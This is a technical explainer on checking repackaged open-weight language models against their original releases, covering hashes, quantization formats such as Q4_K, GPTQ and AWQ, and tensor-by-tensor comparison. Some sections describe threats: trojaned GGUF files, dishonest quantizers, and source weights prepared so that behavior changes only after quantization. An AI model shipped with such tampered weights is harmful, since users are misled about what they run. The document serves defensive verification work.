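# Checking quantized, converted and resharded open models against their original releases

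## Why a repackaged model cannot be checked by its hash

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so that anyone can download and run it. The original release is the set of weight files as the developer published them. Many people who run such a model on their own computer never use the original release. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, observe that they typically run a quantized file, which stores the weights at reduced precision and was usually made by a third party. A repackager is anyone other than the developer who converts a model, divides it into different files or quantizes it, and then publishes the result.

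The standard way to check a download is to compare its cryptographic hash with the one listed by the original publisher. This comparison fails for a repackaged model whether or not anyone has tampered with the weights. Other checks exist, but they prove different things.

### Tensors, number formats and files

A model's weights are stored as tensors, which are named arrays of numbers. For example, the tensor "blk.0.attn_q.weight" might be a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The file that Liu and Tsai examined for the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has 339 tensors, and the largest models have many thousands.

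A tensor's number format determines how many bits each number uses and what those bits mean. FP32, also called single precision, was long the default for training neural networks. It uses 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (how large or small the number is) and 23 for the fraction (its significant digits). BF16 uses 16 bits. It keeps the eight exponent bits and cuts the fraction to seven, so it covers the same range with only two or three significant decimal digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits, with five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. It is more precise than BF16 but has a much narrower range, with a maximum value of 65,504. FP8 uses eight bits. Most developers release their models in BF16, and some use FP8.

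Four bits allow only sixteen different codes, too few to cover the spread of values in a whole tensor. Four-bit formats therefore split each tensor into small blocks and store a scale with each block. A weight's approximate value is its code multiplied by the scale, sometimes with an offset added. Storing weights this way is called quantization, and it loses some precision. The quantization step is the distance between two neighboring values that the codes can represent, and the quantization error is the difference between a weight's original and approximate values.

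A model's tensors are stored in one or more files, after a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, format and position. Large models are split into several files, called shards, because a single file of hundreds of gigabytes is awkward to store and download. Resharding means dividing the same weights among a different number or arrangement of files. Developers mostly publish in the safetensors format. The llama.cpp program, which runs models on ordinary computers, instead uses GGUF, which puts the weights, tokenizer, chat template and descriptive metadata into one file. The tokenizer splits text into the units the model reads, and the chat template lays out a conversation as text for the model.

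### What a hash or a signature establishes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Matching hashes are therefore as good as a byte-by-byte comparison. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, used the listed SHA-256 hash of a model still offered by Ollama, a popular program and library for local models, to show that it was a file a researcher had already identified as malicious. The model did not need to be downloaded for this check.

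A hash mismatch is much less informative than a match because it doesn't show how much the files differ. A file that differs from the original in one harmless metadata entry fails the comparison just as a completely different model does.

To add a digital signature, the developer signs a file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder vouched for those bytes. Model signing schemes sign the released files, so their guarantee covers only the original release. A repackager could sign the quantized file too, but Liu and Tsai point out that this would prove only where the file came from, not how it relates to the developer's weights, since a dishonest repackager can sign an altered file just as validly. Cornelißen similarly notes that a hash alone can show that a file is unchanged, but the file may still be harmful.

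### A model with four weights

Suppose a developer publishes a model of four weights in BF16. The table gives each weight's bytes in hexadecimal, its bytes in FP16, and a 4-bit code with a shared scale of 0.25.

| Weight | BF16 bytes | FP16 bytes | 4-bit code | Value the code stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3F00 | 3800 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −1.25 | BFA0 | BD00 | −5 | −1.25 |
| 0.8125 | 3F50 | 3A80 | 3 | 0.75 |
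| 1.75 | 3FE0 | 3F00 | 7 | 1.75 |

The developer's file is eight bytes long, and its hash covers all eight. A repackager who reshards the model puts the first two weights in one file and the last two in another. The bytes of each weight stay the same, but each new file has its own hash, and nobody can compute the original file's hash from those two hashes. In this toy case, a user could join the two files to recover the original. Real shards each begin with their own header, so simply joining them does not work.

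Converting the model from BF16 to FP16 changes the bytes of every weight, though here it changes no values. The same two bytes can represent different numbers in the two formats. For example, 3F00 is 0.5 in BF16 and 1.75 in FP16. Some conversions also change values. A weight of one hundred-millionth can be stored in BF16 but becomes zero in FP16, because it is smaller than the smallest positive number FP16 can hold.

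Quantization changes the values too. Dividing 0.8125 by the scale, 0.25, gives 3.25, which rounds to the code 3. That code represents 0.75, so the quantization error is 0.0625, a quarter of a step. The four codes fit into two bytes and the scale takes another two, which halves the file size. The reduction is larger in a real model, where 32 or more weights commonly share a scale.

Now suppose someone changes the last code from 7 to 6 before publishing. Neither this file nor the one without the change matches the developer's hash, so the comparison cannot help a user tell them apart.

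### Who repackages models, and why

People repackage models mainly to reduce the memory they need. A model with 8 billion weights needs 32 gigabytes in FP32, 16 in BF16 and about 4.5 in a typical 4-bit format, and only the last fits comfortably on a common laptop or graphics card. People also repackage models to make them work with particular software. A program built around GGUF needs a GGUF file, and users of MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework for its own chips, want files in its layout, but developers often publish neither.

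On 26 November 2026, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of them, about 7%, were GGUF repositories, holding 2.56 petabytes of weights. In May, Delangue (2026), the chief executive of Hugging Face, counted 176,000 public GGUF models, with about 9,200 new ones a month in March and April, up from 5,100 a month from October to February.

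The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year report, says that repositories declaring the GGUF library grew by 464% in seven months. Delangue's monthly counts cannot account for nearly that much growth, so much of the rise probably came from repositories newly labeled as GGUF. Labels on the site are loose in any case. Hugging Face has no single flag for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models there, had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

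Developers publish very few of these conversions themselves. The AI Wire reports that Qwen's own team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that 61 of the 100 most popular language models had at least two independent publishers, with a median of three publishers per model. They then grouped versions of the same model, in the same quantization configuration, from different publishers. In 724 of the 738 groups (98.1%), no two publishers had byte-identical files.

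A user cannot instead check one repackager's hash against another's, because their files can differ, sometimes only slightly. Wang and Buyya compared 42 pairs of files in detail. In 19 pairs, the files shared at least 90% of their one-megabyte chunks but had different hashes. In the other 23, the publishers had made different choices about the importance matrix, a set of statistics from running the model on sample text that the quantizer uses to determine which errors matter most. Either one publisher had used no matrix, or the two had used different sample text. The tensors in these 23 pairs had the same names and shapes, but almost every chunk differed.

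A few repackaging accounts receive a large share of model downloads, though how concentrated the work appears depends on the measure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal download records up to August 2025 to study models less than a year old. One account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of those downloads, and together with two other repackaging groups, comfy and mlx-community, it had over 22%. These data are more than a year old and include image and video models. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, because automated systems and repeated pulls inflate them, particularly for small models, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models. Hugging Face's mid-2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranked Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized builds, as the third-largest source of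 derivative models on the site.

Liu and Tsai's census found publishers to be more dispersed. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories of August 2026, two contained no GGUF weight file, and the other 198 came from 61 publishers, an average of about three each. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports the sharpest concentration, with three accounts producing 52% of 8,164 compressed copies. Its sample contains only models whose safety training had been removed, so the share may not hold for ordinary models. The largest of the three accounts is a semi-automated service that takes requests from the public, and another belongs to a student who has published more than 26,000 models. The third account's profile and models are no longer on Hugging Face, so anyone who still has one of its files can't look up its page there.

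### Four meanings of "the same model"

Calling a repackaged file "the same model" as the original can mean any of four relations, listed here from the strictest requirement on the bytes to the loosest.

- Identical bytes: the files match the developer's bit for bit, and so do their hashes.
- Identical values: every tensor of the original has a counterpart with the same shape and exactly the same numbers, whatever the number format or the division into files.
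- Faithful derivation: the file is exactly what the declared procedure yields from the declared source.
- Behavioral equivalence: the two versions give the same or nearly the same outputs, within a stated margin and on stated inputs.

Resharding changes the bytes in a model's files but not the values of its weights. The same is true of a conversion that preserves every number, as in the four-weight example. However, identical values only show that the tensors match, and a file with all the right weights can still have a different chat template.

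Quantization also changes the values, so the strongest claim a repackager can make about a quantized file is that it was faithfully derived from the source weights. Liu and Tsai write this claim as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where Q is the published file and T is the quantization procedure. W is the source weights, θ the recipe (which quantization type each tensor gets), C the importance matrix if there is one, and M the tokenizer, chat template and metadata. E is the build environment: the quantizer's version, its compiler and compiler settings, and the type of processor. A verifier who has all five inputs can run T again and compare the hash of the resulting file with that of the published one. If any input is missing, the hashes may differ even when the published file was faithfully derived.

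Faithful derivation concerns how a file was produced, and does not imply that the file behaves like its source. Faithful quantization can degrade a model, and for some source models it can change behavior substantially. Matching behavior does not imply faithful derivation either, because two versions can agree on every input tested even if one of them was not produced by the declared procedure.

### Mistakes, cheating quantizers and prepared sources

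A repackaged file can differ from what its user expects for three distinct reasons, and a check that works for one may be useless for another.

First, a repackager may make an honest mistake, such as starting from an outdated revision of the source, using a converter with a bug, or labeling the result wrongly. Unrecorded choices can also look like mistakes to outsiders. Liu and Tsai examined a quantized IBM Granite model whose page named only a standard 4-bit preset, although the repackager had kept the attention tensors at higher precision than that preset prescribes. Nothing suggests bad intent, but a rebuild from the label alone does not match the repackaged model.

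A cheating quantizer starts from honest weights but publishes something other than their faithful quantization. The natural defense is to rebuild the file from those weights and compare the two. Liu and Tsai show that a mismatch proves tampering when all honest rebuilds agree, but not when they can differ. They also identify a borderline case in which a repackager picks the importance matrix with bad intent, declares it, and quantizes exactly as stated, producing a file that passes the rebuild check.

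In the third case, someone has prepared the full-precision source so that its behavior changes once it is quantized. The quantization is done faithfully, so rebuilding the file from that source reproduces it exactly, and Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect this case. The repackager may be innocent. In the 10a Labs data, only 24% of the accounts that produced modified models also repackaged any, and the repackagers used other people's public repositories with no sign of coordination.

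## How a quantized file is computed from the original weights

To judge whether a quantized file was faithfully derived from the original weights, a verifier has to know which codes quantizing those weights would produce. In most GGUF files, each code is a weight divided by a scale and rounded. In some other formats, the code also depends on the neighboring weights and on sample text that the quantizer ran through the model.

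### Rounding to the nearest code

The simplest method takes one block of weights at a time and follows three rules:

1. scale = largest magnitude in the block ÷ largest code
2. code = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest integer
3. restored value = scale × code

The program that runs the model applies the third rule. If eight weights are stored as 4-bit codes from −7 to 7 and their largest magnitude is 0.70, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10.

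| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Code | Restored value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.43 | −4.3 | −4 | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.61 | −6.1 | −6 | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| 0.34 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Neighboring restored values differ by the scale, so the quantization step here is 0.10. Rounding to the nearest integer changes a number by at most half a unit, so the error is at most half a step, or 0.05.

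The typical error is smaller. If weights fall evenly within a step of size Δ, the error is equally likely to take any value between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. Its average square is then Δ²/12, so the root-mean-square error is Δ/√12, about 0.29 of a step. Kurt (2026) uses this model in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* to show that each additional bit roughly halves the step and so cuts the average squared error to about a quarter. For the eight weights, Δ/√12 is 0.0289 and the actual root-mean-square error is 0.0287, though such a small sample would not usually agree this well.

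One large weight makes the step larger for its whole block. If the first weight were 2.80 instead of 0.70, the step would be 0.40, and 0.12, −0.08 and 0.04 would all round to zero. With smaller blocks, each large weight affects fewer others.

Q4_0, an older 4-bit GGUF type, stores weights in blocks of 32 with one FP16 scale per block, which takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. It also uses the sixteenth code, −8, by choosing the scale so that the weight largest in magnitude lands exactly on it. For the eight weights above, the scale becomes −0.0875, and the total squared error falls from 0.0066 to 0.0029. However, a weight of −0.70 in the same block would need the code 8, and the highest code is 7. It would be stored as 7 and decoded as −0.6125, a full step away. This clipping is the main exception to the half-step bound.

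### The k-quant algorithm

The k-quants replace the first rule with a search for a better scale. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), a paper about attacks on GGUF files, describes k-quants as the most widely uploaded GGUF types. It also contains, to the researchers' knowledge, the first formal description of the algorithm outside its source code.

A k-quant divides each tensor into superblocks of 256 weights, and each superblock into sub-blocks. The 4-bit and 5-bit types have eight sub-blocks of 32 weights, and the 2-bit, 3-bit and 6-bit types have sixteen of 16. Every sub-block has its own scale. In the 2-bit, 4-bit and 5-bit types, each sub-block also has a minimum, so a restored value is scale × code + minimum. The minimum helps when the weights in a sub-block are not centered on zero.

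The 4-bit type, Q4_K, has codes from 0 to 15. The quantizer computes them as follows:

1. It gives each weight an importance, which determines how much an error on that weight counts. Without an importance matrix, this is the weight's magnitude plus the root-mean-square of its sub-block, so errors on large weights count for more.
2. It takes the range of the sub-block, from the smallest weight (or zero, if all are positive) to the largest, and divides it by 15 to get a starting scale.
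3. It tries 21 other scales, dividing the range by 14, 14.1 and so on up to 16. For each one it rounds the weights to codes, then calculates the scale and minimum that best fit those codes. It keeps the combination with the smallest weighted squared error.
4. It quantizes the eight scales themselves to 6-bit integers, and does the same with the eight minimums.
5. It discards the codes from the search and rounds every weight again, using the scales and minimums as the file will store them.

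The fit in step 3 is ordinary weighted least squares. For weights x, codes q and importances w, it finds the scale s and minimum m that minimize Σw(x − sq − m)²:

s = (Σw · Σwxq − Σwx · Σwq) ÷ (Σw · Σwq² − (Σwq)²)

m = (Σwx − s · Σwq) ÷ Σw

If m comes out positive, the quantizer sets it to zero and fits the scale alone.

In a simplified case with no minimum and equal importances, the best scale for the codes of the eight weights in the table is Σxq ÷ Σq² = 12.28 ÷ 121 = 0.1015. Moving the scale from 0.10 to 0.1015 lowers the total squared error from 0.0066 to 0.0063. A trial scale of 0.105 would change the code for the weight 0.26 from 3 to 2. Even after refitting, the error would be 0.0071, so the search would reject this scale. Because the search compares sums of floating-point numbers, a compiler setting can occasionally change which candidate it selects.

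Steps 4 and 5 matter because the stored scale differs slightly from the one the search found. Suppose the largest scale in a superblock is 0.0063. The quantizer stores a unit of 0.0063 ÷ 63 = 0.0001 and rounds every scale to a whole number of these units. If the search found a scale of 0.00237 for a sub-block, the stored scale is 24 units, or 0.0024. If the sub-block's minimum is −0.02, a weight of 0.0049 lies 0.0249 above it. Dividing 0.0249 by the search's scale of 0.00237 gives 10.51, which rounds to 11, but dividing by the stored scale of 0.0024 gives 10.375, which rounds to 10, the code written to the file.

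Modular's *block_Q4_K*, a reference page for a programming library that reads these files, lists what one superblock contains:

| Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|
| FP16 unit for the scales | 2 |
| FP16 unit for the minimums | 2 |
| Eight 6-bit scales and eight 6-bit minimums | 12 |
| 256 4-bit codes | 128 |
| Total | 144 |

Q4_K uses 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_0 takes the same space, but it uses all 16 bits per 32 weights beyond the 4-bit values for a single scale, while Q4_K fits both a scale and a minimum into them.

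The name Q4_K specifies this layout and how to decode it, but not the search used to choose the scales. The Rust library rlx writes valid k-quant files with a simpler search, at slightly lower quality according to its documentation. A verifier who knows only a k-quant tensor's type therefore can't assume that llama.cpp's search produced its scales. For older types, such as Q4_0, rlx's output is byte-identical to llama.cpp's.

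### The importance matrix

Each output of a layer is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, so a weight that is off by e shifts the output by e × a, where a is its input. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the expected squared error of the output is the sum, over all the weights, of e² times the average of a², so an error on a weight whose input is usually near zero adds little.

The importance matrix holds these averages of a² over its sample text. All weights in one column of a tensor receive the same input, so they share one value. The quantization code enforces this: whisper.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, a copy of llama.cpp's quantization source that comes with a speech-recognition program, checks that the number of values matches the number of columns. A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 17 million weights but only 4,096 importance values. (In models that divide a layer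 into several "experts", each expert has its own set.)

When Q4_K has an importance matrix, it replaces the importance in step 1 with the matrix's value for the weight's column times √(σ² + x²), where x is the weight and σ² is twice the average squared weight in the superblock. It also uses a finer search, with 37 candidates instead of 21.

The matrix can change a weight's code without changing that weight's importance. In the simplified example, suppose the column containing the weight 0.34 is ten times as important as the others. The best-fitting scale for the original codes then rises from 0.1015 to 0.1062, which reduces the error on 0.34 from 0.04 to 0.02. But 0.26 divided by 0.1062 is 2.45, so the final rounding changes the code for 0.26 from 3 to 2.

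llama.cpp's *quantize*, the official guide to the quantization tool, calls the use of an importance matrix "highly recommended". The quantized file does not contain the matrix. In a k-quant tensor, its influence survives only through the scales and minimums, because the final rounding in step 5 ignores importance.

### What a label such as Q4_K_M means

A label such as Q4_K_M names a recipe that assigns a quantization type to each tensor. Recipes mix types because, according to Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation, a good mixture has much lower quantization error for only slightly more bits per weight.

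According to the source code in whisper.cpp, Q4_K_M stores most of the large tensors as Q4_K. It uses the 6-bit type Q6_K for the output tensor, which produces the scores for the next token. In about half of the layers, it also uses Q6_K for attn_v in the attention part and ffn_down in the feed-forward part. These layers are the first eighth, the last eighth and every third layer in between (16 layers in a 32-layer model). It leaves the small normalization tensors unquantized.

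The Q4_K_M recipe stores 1.53 billion of Llama-3.1-8B's 8.03 billion weights in Q6_K, at 6.5625 bits each, and nearly all the rest at 4.5 bits. The calculated average is 4.89 bits per weight, and llama.cpp lists a measured 4.8944 for the same model. It lists 4.6672 for Q4_K_S, the "small" recipe, which makes fewer exceptions to the 4.5-bit rate and uses fewer bits for them. Kurt gives about 4.5 bits for Q4_K_M, which is the rate of the Q4_K type alone.

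The same label can also produce different assignments in different models. If a model uses one tensor for both its input embeddings and its output, that tensor gets Q6_K, while a separate embedding tensor would get Q4_K. A tensor whose rows do not divide into groups of 256 falls back to an older type, Q5_0. Supplying an importance matrix can also change the assignments. With the label Q4_0, it moves the ffn_down tensors in the first eighth of the layers to Q4_1, which stores an offset as well as a scale.

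Repackagers can also override the recipe. One option in the tool assigns types to selected tensors by name, and another turns mixing off. The quantizer still writes the chosen label into the file's metadata, so a file marked Q4_K_M may hold a quite different mixture. But the file's header lists the type actually used for each tensor.

### Error-compensating rounding in GPTQ

All the methods so far end by rounding a weight to a nearby code without regard to the errors on other weights. GPTQ, a common method for files that run on graphics cards, lets those errors influence the rounding. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, set out to minimize the error in a layer's output, ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W holds the original weights, Ŵ the quantized ones and X the inputs recorded from sample text. Their quantizer works through the columns of W in a fixed order. It rounds one column to the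 nearest codes, measures the error, and adjusts all the columns still to come so that they offset as much of it as possible. When it has rounded the weight w in column j to the value q, it changes the weight in each later column k of that row by

−(w − q) × [H⁻¹]ₖⱼ ÷ [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Here H = 2XXᵀ describes how strongly the inputs vary together, restricted to the columns that are not yet rounded.

For example, a row has two weights, both 0.34, and the quantization step is 0.10. Their inputs each have an average power of one, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Nearest rounding turns both weights into 0.30. Because the inputs usually rise and fall together, the two errors of 0.04 add up in the output. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.30, but then adds 0.9 × 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.376 and rounds to 0.40. The second weight is now 0.06 from its original value, more than half a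 step, but the average squared error of the output is 0.0009, about a seventh of the 0.0061 from nearest rounding.

Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) explain geometrically why this works in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*. If codes could be any integers, the possible outputs of a quantized row would form a lattice, a regular grid of points, and quantizing the row would mean finding a grid point close to the original output. When inputs are correlated, the grid is skewed, and rounding each coordinate separately can miss closer points. They prove that GPTQ, run from the last column to the first, is identical to Babai's nearest plane algorithm, a 1986 method for finding such points. The proof also gives a limit on a layer's total output error when no weight is clipped. A single weight's error can still exceed half a step, because corrections from many earlier columns can accumulate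 on a later one.

### Rescaling channels in AWQ

AWQ, another common method for graphics cards, also uses sample text but keeps nearest rounding. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that a small share of a model's channels (the columns that each multiply one input) matters far more than the rest. When they quantized OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the channels in FP16 lowered it to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest inputs, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights.

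Since mixing number formats within a tensor slows the hardware down, AWQ protects these channels by multiplying their weights by a factor s before rounding and dividing the matching inputs by s. The division cancels the multiplication and shrinks the rounding error on the weight by a factor of s, as long as the rounding step stays the same. In the eight-weight block, with s = 2, 0.34 becomes 0.68, which rounds to 0.70. Halving that gives 0.35, so the error is 0.01 instead of 0.04.

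If the factor is too large, some blocks get a new largest weight, which makes the step coarser for the other weights there. In the test on OPT-6.7B, scaling the top 1% of channels by 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92, and scaling them by 4 gave 12.36. AWQ therefore sets each channel's factor to the average size of its input raised to a power α, and searches for a good α between 0 and 1. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of the energy use of quantized models, describes the same sequence in AutoAWQ, a library that implements AWQ, which first rescales the weights and then rounds them all uniformly.

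### Which codes a verifier can predict

To find the correct code for a weight in a k-quant tensor, a verifier can read the scale and minimum from the file, subtract the minimum from the original weight, divide by the scale and round. In the earlier example, with a scale of 0.0024 and a minimum of −0.02, the weight 0.0049 must have the code 10. A code of 11 would need an explanation, such as a different source model, different software or a deliberate edit. Two codes are plausible only when the weight is almost exactly halfway between them.

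This check needs neither the importance matrix nor a repeat of the search, but it doesn't verify the stored scales and minimums. A repackager could alter a scale, round every weight correctly with the altered value, and still pass. The rule also doesn't apply to the 2-bit and 3-bit types in GGUF's i-quant family, which encode several weights together as one entry from a fixed table, so no weight has a correct code of its own.

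For an AWQ file, the verifier also needs the channel factors, because the stored tensor approximates the rescaled weights. Lin and colleagues note that the division by these factors can usually be merged into the preceding operation, so comparing that operation's tensor with its original version can reveal the factors.

With GPTQ, the original weight and the scale are not enough to predict every code, because the method may correctly choose a code one step from the nearest, as in the two-weight example. Only the first column that the quantizer processes is sure to hold the nearest codes. To predict the others, a verifier has to rerun the procedure with the same sample inputs, column order and damping (a small constant added to H for numerical stability). This is practical, since Frantar and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics processor for a model with 175 billion weights.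 But the results may not match exactly, because one code that rounds differently on the verifier's machine changes the corrections to later columns and can change their codes too.

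## Comparing tensors after resharding, casting and format conversion

To check a quantized weight against the original, a verifier first has to find the matching original weight. A converter has usually rearranged the model before quantization. llama.cpp's converter turns a developer's safetensors files into a GGUF file in FP16, BF16 or FP32, and the quantizer works from that file. The converter renames tensors, reorders the rows of some, merges others and may change the number format.

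Resharding and many format conversions lose no information. A verifier can prove this for a particular file by matching every number in the original release with the same number in the repackaged one. A tool that compares tensors by name and position would report differences almost everywhere, so the verifier first has to account for the converter's changes to names and positions.

### The procedure

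1. Read the headers of all files on both sides, and list each tensor's name, number format and shape.
2. Translate the original tensor names into the naming scheme of the repackaged file.
3. If either side splits single tensors across files, join the pieces along the axis of the split.
4. Apply the converter's known rearrangements to the original tensors, or reverse them in the repackaged ones.
5. Convert both sides to a number format that can hold every value of each exactly. FP32 works for BF16 and FP16.
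6. Compare the bits of each pair of tensors, or compare their hashes.
7. List every tensor that exists on only one side, and find a specific reason for it.

The two releases have identical values if step 6 finds no differences and step 7 leaves nothing unexplained. The comparison needs no tolerance, because an exact conversion should not change any bits. The verifier needs a copy of the original release but can compare one tensor at a time, so checking even a very large model does not take much memory.

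Step 1 can be done before downloading the model. *Does this pack keep what it claims?*, a web tool for checking quantized repositories, fetches only the safetensors headers and the configuration file, which come to a few kilobytes for a 27-gigabyte model. Headers reveal missing tensors and wrong shapes, but not altered weights.

The format in step 5 must represent the values from both files exactly. In the four-weight model, the weight 0.8125 is stored in FP16 as the bytes 3A80. Someone could change these to 3A81, or about 0.81299. If the verifier converted the FP16 file back to BF16 to match the developer's format, the edited weight would round to 0.8125 because BF16 has fewer fraction bits, and the edit would be hidden. In FP32 the two values remain different.

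Verifiers should also use an up-to-date reader, since a malicious file can exploit bugs in the program that opens it. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes a bug in llama.cpp's GGUF reader that could make it read or write outside its own memory. The developers have fixed the bug.

### Matching names and joining shards

Different formats use different names for the same tensor. Llama models on Hugging Face have a tensor called "model.layers.1.input_layernorm", which is named "blk.1.attn_norm" in llama.cpp. Some names are hard to guess, such as "exp_probs_b.bias" for "e_score_correction_bias" in MiniMax-M2 models. The verifier should therefore use the converter's table for the model's architecture and match complete names. Searching for part of a name can find the wrong tensor. For example, a search for "output.weight" also finds "attn_output.weight",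 which is a different tensor.

Most sharded releases keep each tensor whole and distribute the tensors among files. An index file lists the shard that contains each tensor. llama.cpp's *convert-hf-to-gguf.py* uses this index to collect the tensor names, and *paligemma to gguf*, a conversion script for a Google vision model, needs only about a dozen lines of code to find and read any tensor this way. For these releases, the shards can be joined by combining their lists of tensors.

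Software that runs one model on several processors may instead split individual tensors. *Dynamic weight loading*, part of Hugging Face's Transformers documentation, lists the axis for each kind of split. A column-wise split divides a matrix by its outputs, along the second-to-last axis, and a row-wise split divides it by its inputs, along the last. Stacks of experts are split along the first axis, so each processor gets whole experts.

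Many models multiply the same input by a "gate" matrix and an "up" matrix, and some software stores the two as one fused tensor. If each matrix is divided into four parts, the fused tensor is G0 G1 G2 G3 U0 U1 U2 U3. When Transformers divides it between two processors, one gets G0 G1 U0 U1 and the other gets G2 G3 U2 U3. Joining these pieces end to end gives the wrong order. The verifier has to separate gate from up in each piece, join the gate parts, join the up parts, and then put the two results together. Tensors that the software doesn't cut may appear in several files, and all the copies should match.

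### Rearrangements in honest conversions

Transformers can also load GGUF files, which requires reversing many of llama.cpp's changes. Hugging Face (2024) publishes the code for this, and it serves as a list of what a verifier has to undo. The main cases are:

| Models | In the original release | In the GGUF file | To reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Query and key rows in two halves per head | The two halves interleaved | In each head, take every other row from the first, then the remaining rows |
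| BLOOM | Fused attention matrix, with each head's query, key and value rows together | All query rows, then all key rows, then all value rows | Split into three and regroup by head |
| GPT-2 | Attention and feed-forward matrices with inputs as rows | The same matrices with outputs as rows | Transpose |
| Qwen and MiniMax models with experts | Separate matrices for each expert | One three-dimensional stack per type of matrix | Slice along the first axis |
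| Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Nemotron | Normalization weight w | w + 1 | Subtract 1 |
| Mamba | A parameter a | −exp(a) | Change the sign and take the logarithm |

The Llama reordering comes from rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors. Llama-3.1-8B has 128 rows per attention head. The Hugging Face version pairs row 0 with row 64, row 1 with row 65 and so on, while llama.cpp's code for Llama models pairs neighboring rows. Its converter therefore writes the rows in the order 0, 64, 1, 65, and so on up to 63, 127. A direct comparison finds 126 of the 128 rows in each head different, because only the first and last stay in place. The model behaves the same because attention depends on the dot product of a query and a key, and the converter reorders both in the same way.

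To reverse the rotary reordering, the verifier needs the number of heads, which can differ between queries and keys. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 query heads and eight key heads. If the configuration lacks these numbers, Hugging Face's code leaves the rows as they are, and a faithful conversion then appears to differ from the original. The direction of the reordering also matters. Hugging Face's documentation lists the reordering as its own reverse, but applying it twice restores the original order only for heads of up to four rows.

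A verifier has to take the correct row order from the model's architecture and the converter's code, rather than accept any order that makes the tensors match. An attacker could reorder the query rows and leave the key rows alone, which would keep every number in the file but ruin the model. A similar error occurred by accident in llama.cpp, when its conversion path for NVFP4, a 4-bit format, left out the reordering of query and key rows. The fix, llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*, lowered TinyLlama-1.1B's perplexity from 4,419 to 43.9, in line with the 44.0 of a BF16 version.

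The way expert matrices are stored can greatly change a model's tensor count. A layer with 128 experts, each with a gate, an up and a down matrix, has 384 separate matrices in a typical original release. The llama.cpp change *ggml : mul_mat_id use the same tensor for all the experts* added code that stacks matrices of the same type, leaving three tensors. VeOmni, a training framework, also fuses gate with up, leaving two. Standard loaders can't read VeOmni's layout until someone converts it back, according to its *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*.

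For these stacks, the shapes in the file's header are the best guide to the right axis. Hugging Face's worked example for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from Mistral, joins gate and up along axis 1 but prints the shapes that would result from joining along axis 2. GGUF headers are also easy to misread, because they list a tensor's dimensions in the reverse of the safetensors order. Unlike the GPT-2 transposition, this reversal alone doesn't move any bytes.

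The operations in the last two rows of the table change the tensor values. Gemma's original code adds 1 to each stored normalization weight when the model runs, while llama.cpp adds it once, during conversion. In January 2026, kitaekatt, a contributor to the inference program vLLM, proposed a fix for Gemma 2 files that produced gibberish because vLLM did not account for the added 1.

Subtracting 1 does not always restore the original weight exactly. FP32 can hold 1 + w exactly for any BF16 weight w of ordinary size down to about 0.000015, but below that the sum can lose some of w's digits. Adding 1 to the original weight in FP32 and comparing the sums is safer. Mamba, an architecture that mostly replaces attention with a running state, needs similar care. Taking an exponential and then a logarithm does not always give back the same bits, so the verifier should compute −exp(a) from the original.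 Even then, a correct conversion can fail an exact comparison, because two math libraries may round the exponential differently in the last digit. Such failures are rare, and this one affects only small tensors.

### Tensors that exist on only one side

A common reason for an extra tensor is tied embeddings, where a model uses one tensor both to embed input tokens and to score the next token. Some tools save this tensor twice. llama.cpp's *convert : fix autoawq gemma* fixes the conversion of Gemma models that gained an output tensor, "lm_head.weight", when AutoAWQ quantized them. The converter could not map that name, so it now skips the tensor. A verifier should compare the extra tensor with the embedding tensor before skipping it. If it is a copy, the two will match bit for bit, at least before quantization.

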